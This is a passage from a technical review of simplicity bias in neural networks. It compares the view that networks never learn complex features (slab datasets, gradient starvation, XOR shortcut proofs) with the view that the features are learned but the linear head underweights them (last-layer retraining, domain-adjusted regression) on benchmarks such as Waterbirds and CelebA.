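# Simplicity bias and feature replication in deep networks under distribution shift

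## Backbones, linear heads and distribution shift

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to rely on simple features when more complex features also predict the label. Suppose a network learns to tell photographs of white swans from photographs of black bears. Either colour or shape alone separates the two classes. A network that uses only colour makes no mistakes on the training photographs or on new ones like them, but it labels a black swan a bear and a polar bear a swan. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, introduced the problem with a version of this example in which polar bears are the exception. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, added that the background would also separate the classes.

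Such a network may fail because it never learned shape, or because it learned shape but does not use it, and the literature contains both explanations. If the network did learn shape, a new final layer may be enough to repair it, but otherwise the repair has to reach the whole network or its training data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, refitted the last layer of large image networks in minutes on a single graphics processor. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tried to reconcile the two explanations by proposing that the network learns both features but stores the simple one many times over.

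### Standard training and the two parts of a classifier

Most of this research starts from standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Each training example is an input x with a label y, and a loss function assigns a penalty that grows as the network's score for the correct label falls. ERM looks for the weights with the lowest average penalty over all training examples, using gradient descent to change the weights in small steps. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) explain in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that when examples come from several sources, ERM pools them and discards the record of which source each came from. The average loss also doesn't depend on why the network gives a correct answer, so recognising a swan by its colour lowers the loss just as recognising it by its shape does.

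A deep classifier has two parts, a backbone and a linear head. The backbone, f, is every layer except the last, and it maps the input x to a list of m numbers, f(x), called the representation. The linear head is the last layer, a matrix of weights W with one column for each class. It computes the class scores W^T f(x), so each score is a weighted sum of the m numbers. The network predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the predicted class.

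A toy example shows why the split between backbone and head matters. The representation has two numbers, one that is +1 for a white animal and −1 for a black one, and another that is +1 for a swan's shape and −1 for a bear's. A positive score means "swan". A head with weights 0.9 and 0.1 gives a polar bear 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the network answers "swan". A head with weights 0.1 and 0.9 gives it −0.8, so the network answers "bear". Both heads classify every white swan and black bear correctly, so the training data alone do not rule either out. In simple settings, gradient descent settles on the maximum-margin classifier, the head with the smallest weights that still puts every training example clearly on the correct side. If the backbone had produced no number that tracks shape, polar bears and white swans would get the same score, and no head could classify both correctly.

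From here on, a feature is a property of the input that helps to predict the label, such as colour or shape. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, define it similarly, as the result of applying some function to the input. A unit is one of the m numbers in the representation. Many papers, including that of Addepalli and colleagues, also call units "features", which makes their claims easy to misread. A feature can spread over many units, each of which may also respond to other features. When several units carry the same feature, each of them is called a copy.

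### Core features, spurious features and the groups that expose them

A core feature predicts the label in both the training and test data, while a spurious feature predicts it only in the training data. The standard example, which Nagarajan and colleagues use, is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels and is trained on photographs that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. A network trained by ERM becomes drastically less accurate if every cow in the test photographs stands in a desert and every camel in a meadow.

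Nagarajan and colleagues also define the terms formally. Core features, which they call "invariant", are those used by the classifier with the lowest worst-case error across all the distributions it might face. All other features are spurious. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task and the shifts considered. For example, the background is spurious for naming the animal but core for naming the landscape.

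Spurious features are not always simpler than core features. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reports experiments in which spurious features did harm when they were easier to learn than the core features, but not when they were harder. Failure under shift can also have causes other than simplicity. Nagarajan and colleagues built tasks in which a linear boundary on the core feature classifies every example correctly and the spurious feature is only partly reliable. Classifiers trained by ERM still relied on the spurious feature. A drop in accuracy on shifted data is therefore weak evidence for simplicity bias unless the experimenter controls how complex each feature is.

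Researchers measure the damage in two ways. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which the DomainBed benchmark reports, is accuracy on test data from a different distribution than the training data. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group of test data, where each group is one combination of label and spurious feature (cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass, camels on sand). Computing it also requires knowing the spurious feature of each test example.

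Studies in this literature repeatedly use two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, in the form that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gave them. Waterbirds is a semi-synthetic dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes, so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces, with 162,770 in the training set. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the spurious feature. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 images.

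On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%, the latter below chance. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the same networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the worst group in the training data. A large network can fit a few dozen exceptions without learning a rule that covers new ones. Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the network is trained. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell only to 93.8%, while worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. Comparisons of worst-group accuracy across papers therefore need to account for differences in training.

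### What counts as a simple feature

Everyone in this debate says that networks favour simple features, but they define "simple" differently. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) complain in *Complexity Matters* that different works use "drastically different notions" of how easy a feature is. Most of the debate relies on three of these notions.

Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a feature as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough, but if the two classes alternate along the line in five separate slabs, the boundary needs four. This definition is exact and does not refer to any network, but nobody can count the linear pieces needed to classify photographs by shape. For their image experiments, they stack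 a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a small photograph from CIFAR-10, and treat the digit as the simple feature because it plainly looks simple.

Another approach is to measure how much of the variance in a representation a feature explains. Lampinen and colleagues use linear regression to predict the value of every unit from the value of the feature, and call the share of the total variance explained the feature's strength. To test how strength relates to complexity, they trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to compute two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to compute both perfectly on new data, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance, and its share kept growing long after the networks had learned it. Training on the hard feature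 first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

By a third measure, a feature is simple if gradient descent learns it early. Qiu and colleagues define complexity by the time and pattern of learning. *Beyond Distribution Shift* presents a method for detecting harmful spurious features, based on the premise that networks learn easy features first. This premise is only roughly true. Qiu and colleagues constructed tasks in which the network learned the core and spurious features concurrently, and showed that correction methods that rely on two separate learning phases can fail completely on these tasks.

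These definitions often pick out the same feature, such as colour, but not always. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to classify an object's colour, texture and shape simultaneously. The networks learned colour fastest and shape slowest. In plain convolutional networks, colour also explained the most variance. In ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, shape explained the most variance, even though it was still the slowest to learn. This reversal disappeared in a variant with three objects in each image and two-way labels.

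A feature's scale can also vary independently of the complexity of the boundary it needs. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, and divide availability into amplification (the feature has a larger scale or occurs more often in the input) and nonlinearity. This let them vary scale while keeping two features linear. In one experiment, each image held a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. An 18-layer ResNet relied more on whichever object was made larger, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a similar effect with a single spurious pixel added to images of digits. Brightening the pixel does not change the number of linear pieces that a boundary on it needs, yet ordinary gradient descent learned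 mainly the digit when the pixel was dim and mainly the pixel once it was bright enough.

Other papers define simplicity bias differently. Morwani and colleagues call a network biased towards simplicity when its output depends on only a few directions in the input space, even though the remaining directions would also allow accurate classification. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a measure based on frequency. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the length of the shortest description of the rule plus the data given the rule, so a complex feature shortens the total description once there are enough training examples. The variance measure is the closest fit for studying copies, since a feature that occupies many units of similar scale explains more of the total variance than one that occupies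 a few. Applying results about linear pieces or learning speed to copies requires a further assumption.

### Testing for use and testing for presence

One can test whether a network's output uses a feature by randomising that feature in the input. Shah and colleagues replace its value in each test example with the value from another example drawn at random, and leave everything else unchanged. The feature then carries no information about the label. If accuracy in a balanced two-class task falls to 50%, the network relied on that feature exclusively. If accuracy does not change, the output probably does not depend on the feature. Shah and colleagues also compare the network's scores, because these can shift without changing any answer. For swans and bears, the test would be to recolour the animals at random and count the errors.

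The method requires changing one feature without disturbing the others, which explains the popularity of semi-synthetic datasets. The replacement must also look like ordinary data. Blanking out a feature is easier than randomising it but less safe. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, used images with a 0 or a 1 in the top half. They note that the network may treat a black top half as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

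Randomisation tests only the output. To find out whether the representation contains a feature, researchers freeze the backbone and fit a new linear head to it, which is called linear probing. Kirichenko and colleagues fit theirs on data in which all groups are equally common; on the original training data, the new head could reach high accuracy from the spurious feature alone. The same procedure is called last-layer retraining when its purpose is to repair the classifier.

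A successful probe shows that the information is present and that a weighted sum can extract it, but not that the network's own head uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language networks encode linguistic properties that their task does not need, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives the same warning for interpretability research in general. A successful probe also does not show that training put the information there. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fitted probes to image networks with random weights and decoded an object's colour perfectly, so probe results need to be compared with those from an untrained network.

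A linear probe's failure also does not prove that the network never learned the feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) discusses language networks in which a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones did. This limitation is tolerable in the dispute about linear heads, since a linear head cannot use a feature that no weighted sum can extract.

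Hermann and Lampinen ran both kinds of test on the same small networks. The harder of two features matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easier one did. When the easy feature matched 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard one. Probes could recover the easy feature fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label, but they recovered the hard feature reliably only when the networks were using it. Nonlinear probes did little better. Kirichenko and colleagues found the opposite on some of their stacked images. The network's output followed the simple half so completely that worst-group accuracy was 0%, but a new head predicted the complex half from the same representation with high accuracy.

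## The view that networks do not learn complex features

If a network trained on images of swans and bears ignores shape, the simplest explanation is that it never learned shape. Shah and colleagues supplied both main kinds of evidence for this view, which are proofs about small networks and experiments on artificial datasets, where the experimenter knows exactly which features predict the label.

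### Slabs, digits and photographs

Each example in their synthetic datasets is a list of numbers, 50 by default, and each number is a feature. In a linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold at zero separates them. In a k-slab feature, the two classes alternate across k slabs along the number line. A noisy linear feature is a linear feature in which some examples, 10% by default, fall between −0.1 and 0.1, where the value is unrelated to the label. With the default noise, that feature alone allows at most 95% accuracy.

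The LMS-5 dataset combines one linear feature with 49 five-slab features. MS-(5,7) combines one five-slab feature with 49 seven-slab features, so even its simplest feature is nonlinear. A random rotation mixes the input coordinates before training, so no feature corresponds to a single coordinate. In MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset of stacked images, one class shows a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other shows a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck.

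On these datasets, Shah and colleagues randomised features as described above and measured the randomised AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve on the randomised data. It equals 1.0 when every positive example scores higher than every negative one, and about 0.5 when the scores on a balanced task are unrelated to the labels. Unlike accuracy, it depends on how the scores rank the examples, not on the threshold.

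In fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, randomising the simplest feature lowered the AUC to 0.5. Randomising all the other features at once left it at 1.0, and in the fully connected networks even the distribution of scores hardly changed. The networks were able to learn the slabs, since those trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy from the slabs when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature. Even with 249 slab features available, a network with 2,000 hidden units still relied only on the one linear feature.

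The results on MNIST-CIFAR were similar. Four standard image architectures, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy from the digits, and randomly swapping the photographs did not affect their predictions. Yet a GoogLeNet trained only on the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy.

In all these cases, ignoring the complex features does not lower accuracy as long as the test data resemble the training data. Shah and colleagues tested whether networks would also ignore them when doing so lowers accuracy, by combining a noisy linear feature with seven-slab features. Small fully connected networks trained on the slabs alone reached 100% test accuracy. With the noisy feature present, they reached only 94.0% to 94.9%, and their accuracy fell to about 50% when that feature was randomized. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. But training accuracy was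 98.4% or higher, which is more than the noisy feature alone allows. The networks must have fitted most of the ambiguous training examples one by one, without learning the slab rule that explains them, much as the Waterbirds networks fitted their few exceptions.

Two common remedies also failed on these datasets. Neither averaging several independently trained networks nor adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, made the output depend on the slabs.

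### A proof for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified dataset with d inputs. The first input is +1 or −1 and always matches the label y. The second is a three-slab feature: it is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other. The remaining d − 2 inputs are Gaussian noise. The network has one hidden layer of k units and computes

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ),

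where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output weights vⱼ are random, +1/√k or −1/√k, and stay fixed. Gradient descent changes only the hidden weights wᵢⱼ, which start close to zero. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero once an example scores at least 1 on the correct side.

The first gradient steps explain the outcome. All scores start near zero, so every example contributes to the gradient. The gradient on a hidden weight is proportional to the average of y·xᵢ over the examples that activate its hidden unit. For the linear input, y·x₁ is +1 on every example, so the contributions add up. For the slab input, y·x₂ is 0 in one class and in the other is −1 about as often as +1, so the contributions nearly cancel. They would cancel exactly if the unit's activity did not depend on x₂. With many noise inputs this dependence is weak, and the remaining gradient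 is smaller by a factor of about √d.

After a number of steps that does not grow with d, the weights on the linear input reach about 2/√k. The scores are then close to +1 and −1, the hinge loss is almost zero, and little gradient remains. The weights on the slab input have hardly moved from their random initial values and are smaller by a factor of roughly √d, yet test error is close to zero. The result holds for very wide hidden layers, and even when the linear feature separates the classes by a much smaller gap than the slab does.

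The debate depends on how this theorem differs from the experiments. A randomised AUC of 1.0 shows that the output does not depend on the slabs, but the hidden layers might still compute the slab feature, with the linear head giving it no weight. This cannot happen in the theorem's setting, because the hidden weights never acquire the feature. But the theorem covers only a single hidden layer with fixed output weights, early in training, under a loss whose gradient vanishes at a score of 1. A ResNet-50 trained on MNIST-CIFAR meets none of these conditions. Even in the small network, "never acquires" means only that training adds nothing, since random hidden units can carry some trace of a feature, as the probes of untrained networks showed.

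### Gradient starvation

Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero, so training does not stop once the simple feature fits the data. But training can slow so much that the network fails to learn other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, which it analyzed in a model with one training point per class. It warned that networks would fail to learn informative but rare features. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) worked out the theory in *Gradient Starvation*.

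The mechanism follows from the loss, which for a two-class example is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). Its gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))), which multiplies the example's contribution to every weight in the network, whichever feature the weight serves. The factor falls from 0.5 at a score of zero to 0.007 at a score of 5 on the correct side. Once colour alone gives a photograph of a white swan a score of 5, that photograph pushes the network towards learning shape only about 1/75 as strongly as it did at the start.

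Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that follows their shape. When they are shifted just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network uses only the horizontal axis, even though the resulting boundary passes very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

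Their theorem concerns very wide networks, whose weights move so little during training that the output is approximately a linear function of them. They split this function into separate directions, each with a strength, and say that one direction starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens whenever two directions of unequal strength overlap slightly across the training examples. This confirms the mechanism, but it is weak evidence about backbones. The hidden layers of such a network barely change, so they can hardly learn features. The theorem describes how strongly the output responds to directions that exist from the start.

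The analysis led Pezeshki and colleagues to a remedy, spectral decoupling. It replaces the usual penalty on the size of the weights with a penalty on the size of the scores, (λ/2)·f(x)² for each example, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Very confident scores raise the loss, so colour can no longer reduce an example's gradient to almost zero. In the linear approximation, the penalty removes the coupling through which a strong direction holds back a weak one.

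Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on Coloured MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matches the label for 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels are wrong, which limits any classifier based on shape to 75% accuracy. Test accuracy was 23.7% with standard training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. They tuned all the methods on the test distribution, an advantage that practitioners do not have.

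In a further test on blank coloured images, the standard network and the one with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour equally well. But the standard network's predictions were highly confident. The other network's were not, so shape could override colour when a digit was present. Spectral decoupling had kept the simple feature while allowing a second one to affect the predictions too.

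On CelebA, a variant of the penalty with four tuned settings raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24% and lowered average accuracy by about three points. A method that also uses the group labels reached 87.78%. The penalty's gain fits the view that starvation had kept the networks from learning the core feature, but it also fits the rival view. The penalty affects every layer, so the improvement could come from a backbone that learned more or from a linear head that used the same backbone better.

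### Dependence on a few directions

Experimenters put slabs and digits into the data, but nobody can list the features of ordinary photographs in advance. Morwani and colleagues therefore test whether a network depends on only a few directions of the input space. They count it as biased if its output stays about the same when the part of the input outside those directions is swapped for that of another example, and if a second network trained only on that part still reaches high accuracy. Without the second condition, a network that merely ignores useless inputs would count as biased.

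Their main theorem extends the result of Shah and colleagues to a much larger family of datasets. The features must be independent of one another within each class, and exactly one of them must be linearly separable. Any number of other features can separate the classes perfectly with a nonlinear boundary. The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer, and training adjusts both layers under the cross-entropy loss. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the linear feature.

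Shah and colleagues' proof tracks the early steps of training. This proof instead uses an earlier result that such networks converge to a maximum-margin classifier, and then shows that this classifier uses only the linear feature. The margin that training maximises is the smallest score relative to the size of the network's weights. Robustness to altered inputs depends on a different margin, the distance from the data to the boundary in input space, which would be larger if the network used all the features. This distance can be small even when the first margin is large.

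Morwani and colleagues then ran tests on four datasets. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and its binary version contains two of them, a fish and a breed of dog. To find the directions that matter, the researchers took the leading directions of the hidden layer's weights after training.

| Dataset | Directions kept by P | Accuracy | Accuracy with the rest randomised | Accuracy with P's directions randomised | Second network, trained on the rest |
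|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | 1 | 93.05% | 89.94% | 49.53% | 91.35% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 79.52% | 75.89% | 9.33% | 71.93% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.88% | 91.47% | 62.51% | 89.92% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.69% | 94.15% | 55.20% | 98.95% |

On Waterbirds, three directions out of 2,048 account for nearly all of the accuracy. Randomising the other 2,045 costs less than half a point, yet a second network reaches 89.92% from those alone. (Chance is above 50% on this dataset because it has more landbirds than waterbirds.)

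The 2,048 numbers, however, are the representation that a ResNet-50 had already learned from ImageNet. Morwani and colleagues kept that backbone frozen and trained a small network with one hidden layer on top. The experiment therefore shows that a small network uses only a small part of a rich representation, but not that a backbone trained from pixels fails to learn the rest. The second network's success even supports the rival view, at least for pretrained backbones, because the features that the first network left unused were already in the representation. The effect may also weaken with depth. When they trained networks with two and three hidden layers on the same representation, the weights again concentrated on fewer directions, but less so in the earlier layers.

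### A linear shortcut against an XOR signal

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) provides the strongest recent support for the view that networks do not learn complex features. It drops several simplifications made in the earlier proofs. The network has one hidden layer of finite width, gradient descent trains both layers, and the loss is the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes.

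Every input in their dataset is +1 or −1. The label is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the first two inputs, so it is +1 if they differ and −1 if they agree. Neither input alone predicts the label better than chance, so a network has to combine them. The third input is spurious. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples (the majority group) and has the opposite sign in the remaining fraction λ (the minority group). A smaller λ means a stronger spurious correlation. All other inputs are noise.

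Training has two phases. At the start, each hidden unit's weight on the spurious input takes on the same sign as the unit's output weight. The two then reinforce each other, and the spurious weight grows exponentially. The weights that detect XOR also grow exponentially in this phase, and nothing suppresses them yet, but the spurious weight has a head start of a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs. By the end of the first phase, the network predicts almost entirely from the spurious input.

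The second phase takes most of the training. The network now classifies the majority examples correctly by a large margin, so their gradients shrink, as in gradient starvation. The spurious weight keeps growing, but more slowly, while the growth of the XOR weights becomes exponentially small. As d increases, accuracy at the end of training tends to 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. The network thus fails to learn XOR from about as many examples as would suffice if the spurious input carried no information.

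The proof of the second phase, unlike that of the first, requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority group's share of the data must shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The condition is needed because the network misclassifies minority examples with growing confidence, so their gradients stay large and push the spurious weight down. When these examples are rare enough, their gradients never outweigh those of the majority. If λ is a constant, the spurious weight eventually overshoots the point of balance and starts to shrink, and the suppression of XOR weakens.

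LaBonte and Muthukumar have not fully proved what happens next, but they offer two pieces of preliminary evidence. In simulations with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, several units began to detect XOR after about 500 steps when λ was large enough. These units had small weights on the spurious input, while the other units kept large weights on it and did not detect XOR. The network had split into two separate subnetworks and still retained the spurious feature. The share of units that detect XOR increased with λ.

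The other piece of evidence is a calculation for a single idealised unit. Once the spurious weight has settled, the XOR weight grows exponentially at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ) until it overtakes the spurious weight. The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are in the minority group and about 0.09 when 1% are. On this calculation, a smaller minority group delays the learning of the complex feature but does not prevent it. The calculation ignores the effect of the growing XOR weight on the scores, which is reasonable until shortly before the XOR weight overtakes.

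This work therefore supports the strict form of the view only when exceptions to the spurious feature are vanishingly rare. When exceptions make up a constant share of the data, the hidden layer seems to learn both features in separate units. Last-layer retraining could then work by giving more weight to the units that carry the signal, a connection LaBonte and Muthukumar draw themselves.

### How much data it takes to switch

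If exceptions can move a network to the complex feature, there should be some number of training examples at which the move occurs. Marty and colleagues derive that number from their description-length measure, on the assumption that a network settles on the rule with the lowest total cost in bits. For N training examples, that cost is

description length of the rule + N × average cost of a label given the rule.

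The first term is fixed, and the second, the number of bits needed to correct the rule's predictions, grows with N. A complex rule that predicts better gives a shorter total description once N exceeds its extra description length divided by the bits it saves per label. If a rule based on shape takes 3,000 more bits to describe than one based on colour but saves 0.3 bits per label, the switch to shape should come at 10,000 examples.

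In LMS-5 the linear feature predicts every label, so using the slabs would not shorten the description of the labels, and the theory predicts that no amount of data should make a network switch to them. With the noisy linear feature, one label in ten is unpredictable from that feature and takes one bit to encode, so the slab rule saves 0.1 bits per example. The theory therefore predicts a switch once the number of examples exceeds ten times the extra bits needed to describe the slab rule. The networks of Shah and colleagues did not switch, although they had enough examples to learn the slabs in isolation. Either they needed more data or gradient descent compresses less well than the theory assumes. Shah and colleagues did not measure description lengths, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

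Marty and colleagues measured each feature's description length by training networks on datasets in which only that feature was informative. The faster a network learns the feature, the shorter its description. They used a version of Coloured MNIST with a third feature, a small watermark at the edge of the image whose patterns differ between the sources of the data. For each dataset size, they trained new networks and shuffled one feature at a time to see which mattered most to accuracy. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. When colour was a less reliable guide to the label, the networks switched from colour to the digit's shape at smaller dataset sizes, as the theory predicts.

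More data made the networks more robust only up to a point. The watermark predicts the training labels better than the shape does, but it takes many examples to learn because a network has to memorise its patterns. Reliance on shape therefore peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and fell as the networks learned to use the watermark. In the terms used here, the watermark is a complex spurious feature, and simplicity bias protects against it until the dataset is large enough for the networks to learn it.

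The theory compares rules that each use a single feature, so it predicts sudden switches between features. Real networks switched gradually and used both features for a while. Also, the shuffling test measures whether a network uses a feature, not whether the network represents it. A network trained on too few examples to rely on shape might still represent it, and the compression account gives no way to tell.

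## The view that the features are learned and the linear head misuses them

In 2022, two groups independently tested which features a network's representation contains. Both concluded that the representation usually contains the core feature after standard training, even when the classifier relies on the spurious one. On this view, the problem is mainly the linear head, which gives the spurious feature too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues called their result "contrary to recent findings", meaning those of Shah and colleagues and of Hermann and Lampinen. Later research still builds on it, including LaBonte and Muthukumar's work on XOR.

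### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues' method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), retrains a network's last layer on a small, balanced dataset. They first train the network by ERM on the full training set, without group information, and then freeze the backbone. To build the balanced dataset, they keep every example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. They then replace the old head with one fitted to this dataset by logistic regression.

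In the main experiments, the balanced data come from the validation set, which the backbone has not trained on. This choice matters, and critics of the method have emphasised it. On Waterbirds it leaves about 500 images to fit a head on 2,048 units, so the head could easily overfit. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and average ten heads fitted to different random subsets. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

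With the new heads, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets, since the spurious feature gives the right answer for most images. Group DRO, a method by Sagawa and colleagues that trains the whole network to minimise the worst group's loss, reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% and 88.9%, but it needs group labels for the entire training set. DFR also helped on text, though less. In a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" are the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

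Balanced data alone do not explain these gains. Kirichenko and colleagues trained all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network on only the balanced validation data, and it reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. The backbones trained on biased data had therefore learned something useful that this network did not learn from the small balanced sets.

### Decoding features that the output barely uses

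In a more controlled test, Kirichenko and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which every training image showed a waterbird on a water background or a landbird on a land background. The trained network's worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was only 38.4%. On the same birds against a plain grey background, it reached 94.0%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds. The pattern was the same when a network was trained to name the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. It scored 36.1% on full images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

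These networks kept their original heads, so the heads must have given the bird some weight. For a network trained on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a full image is roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. When the bird and background conflict, the background's contribution is often larger, so this network's head underweights the core feature.

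These networks had also been trained on ImageNet, where they could have learned about birds. The experiments on stacked images avoid this problem because Kirichenko and colleagues trained those networks from scratch. The top half of each image showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the dataset. When the top half always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets, but a new head could recover only the lower digit and the clothing.

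A new head may recover the lower half even if the network did not learn it for the task, since units that detect strokes in a 0 or a 1 may also respond to a 7 or a coat. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained further networks on the top half only and fitted new heads to predict the bottom half. These heads reached 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothing and 61.4% on the vehicles. The networks trained on complete images did clearly better only on the digits, at 99%. The apparent success on the clothing may only reflect transfer from the simple feature. There was little to recover on the vehicles, so MNIST-CIFAR, where Shah and colleagues had reported total reliance on the digit, remains a good case for the opposite view.

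When the top half contradicted the label in 1% or 5% of the training images, however, new heads beat the transfer control on all three datasets and nearly matched networks trained on the bottom half alone. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore claim only that the core feature can be decoded well if the correlation is imperfect or if the two features differ less in complexity than a digit and a photograph do.

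Even then, a stronger correlation can leave less to decode. On a five-class version of Coloured MNIST, where the digit is the core feature, they varied how often colour matched the class:

| Training images in which colour matches the class | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

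A network trained without any correlation reached 94.5% accuracy. When the training correlation was 95%, a new head recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. When it was 100%, accuracy with a new head was still about 17 points lower, which suggests that the backbone also represents the digit less well.

### Training with access to the test domain

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion in a different setting. Their networks train on images from several domains, such as photographs and drawings, and must then classify images from a domain they have never seen. Four datasets from the DomainBed suite supplied the images. The researchers compared three ways of training a pretrained ResNet-50:

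1. They trained the whole network by ERM on the training domains only.
2. They froze the backbone from the first procedure and fitted a new head to data from all domains, including the test domain.
3. They trained the whole network on data from all domains.

They call the second and third procedures "cheating" because access to the test domain defeats the purpose of the task. They still held out the test images. If ERM had failed to learn features that carry over to the new domain, the second procedure should barely improve on existing methods and should fall well short of the third, which can change the backbone.

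The retrained head improved on the best existing results by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to the accuracy of the fully retrained network and sometimes exceeded it, but on a few domains it fell about 5 points short. These results are the basis for the claim that retraining the whole network rarely does much better than retraining only the head.

Rosenfeld and colleagues checked whether the cheating head did well only because a linear head with enough units could fit almost any task. They fit the same kind of head to the pretrained backbone before any training on their datasets. It did not reliably perform well, so ERM on the training domains must have contributed. The size of the representation still matters. When they substantially reduced the number of units, the cheating head's advantage over standard training shrank but did not disappear.

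Training the whole network, rather than only refitting the head, does make a large difference in some other tasks. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely less on texture by refitting its head to images whose texture had been replaced with that of paintings. The new head could emphasise the shape information already present, and the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0% on images in which shape and texture point to different classes. A network trained entirely on the altered images reached 81.4%.

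Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed domain-adjusted regression (DARE) to find a better head without using labels from the test domain. DARE shifts and rescales each training domain's representations so that the units have mean zero, variance one and no correlation with each other. It then fits one head to all domains, requiring that a domain's average representation favour no class. For a new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' rescalings. On Office-Home, one of the four datasets, DARE beat an ordinary head on the same backbone by about 3 points in every domain.

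### Whether robust training improves the backbone

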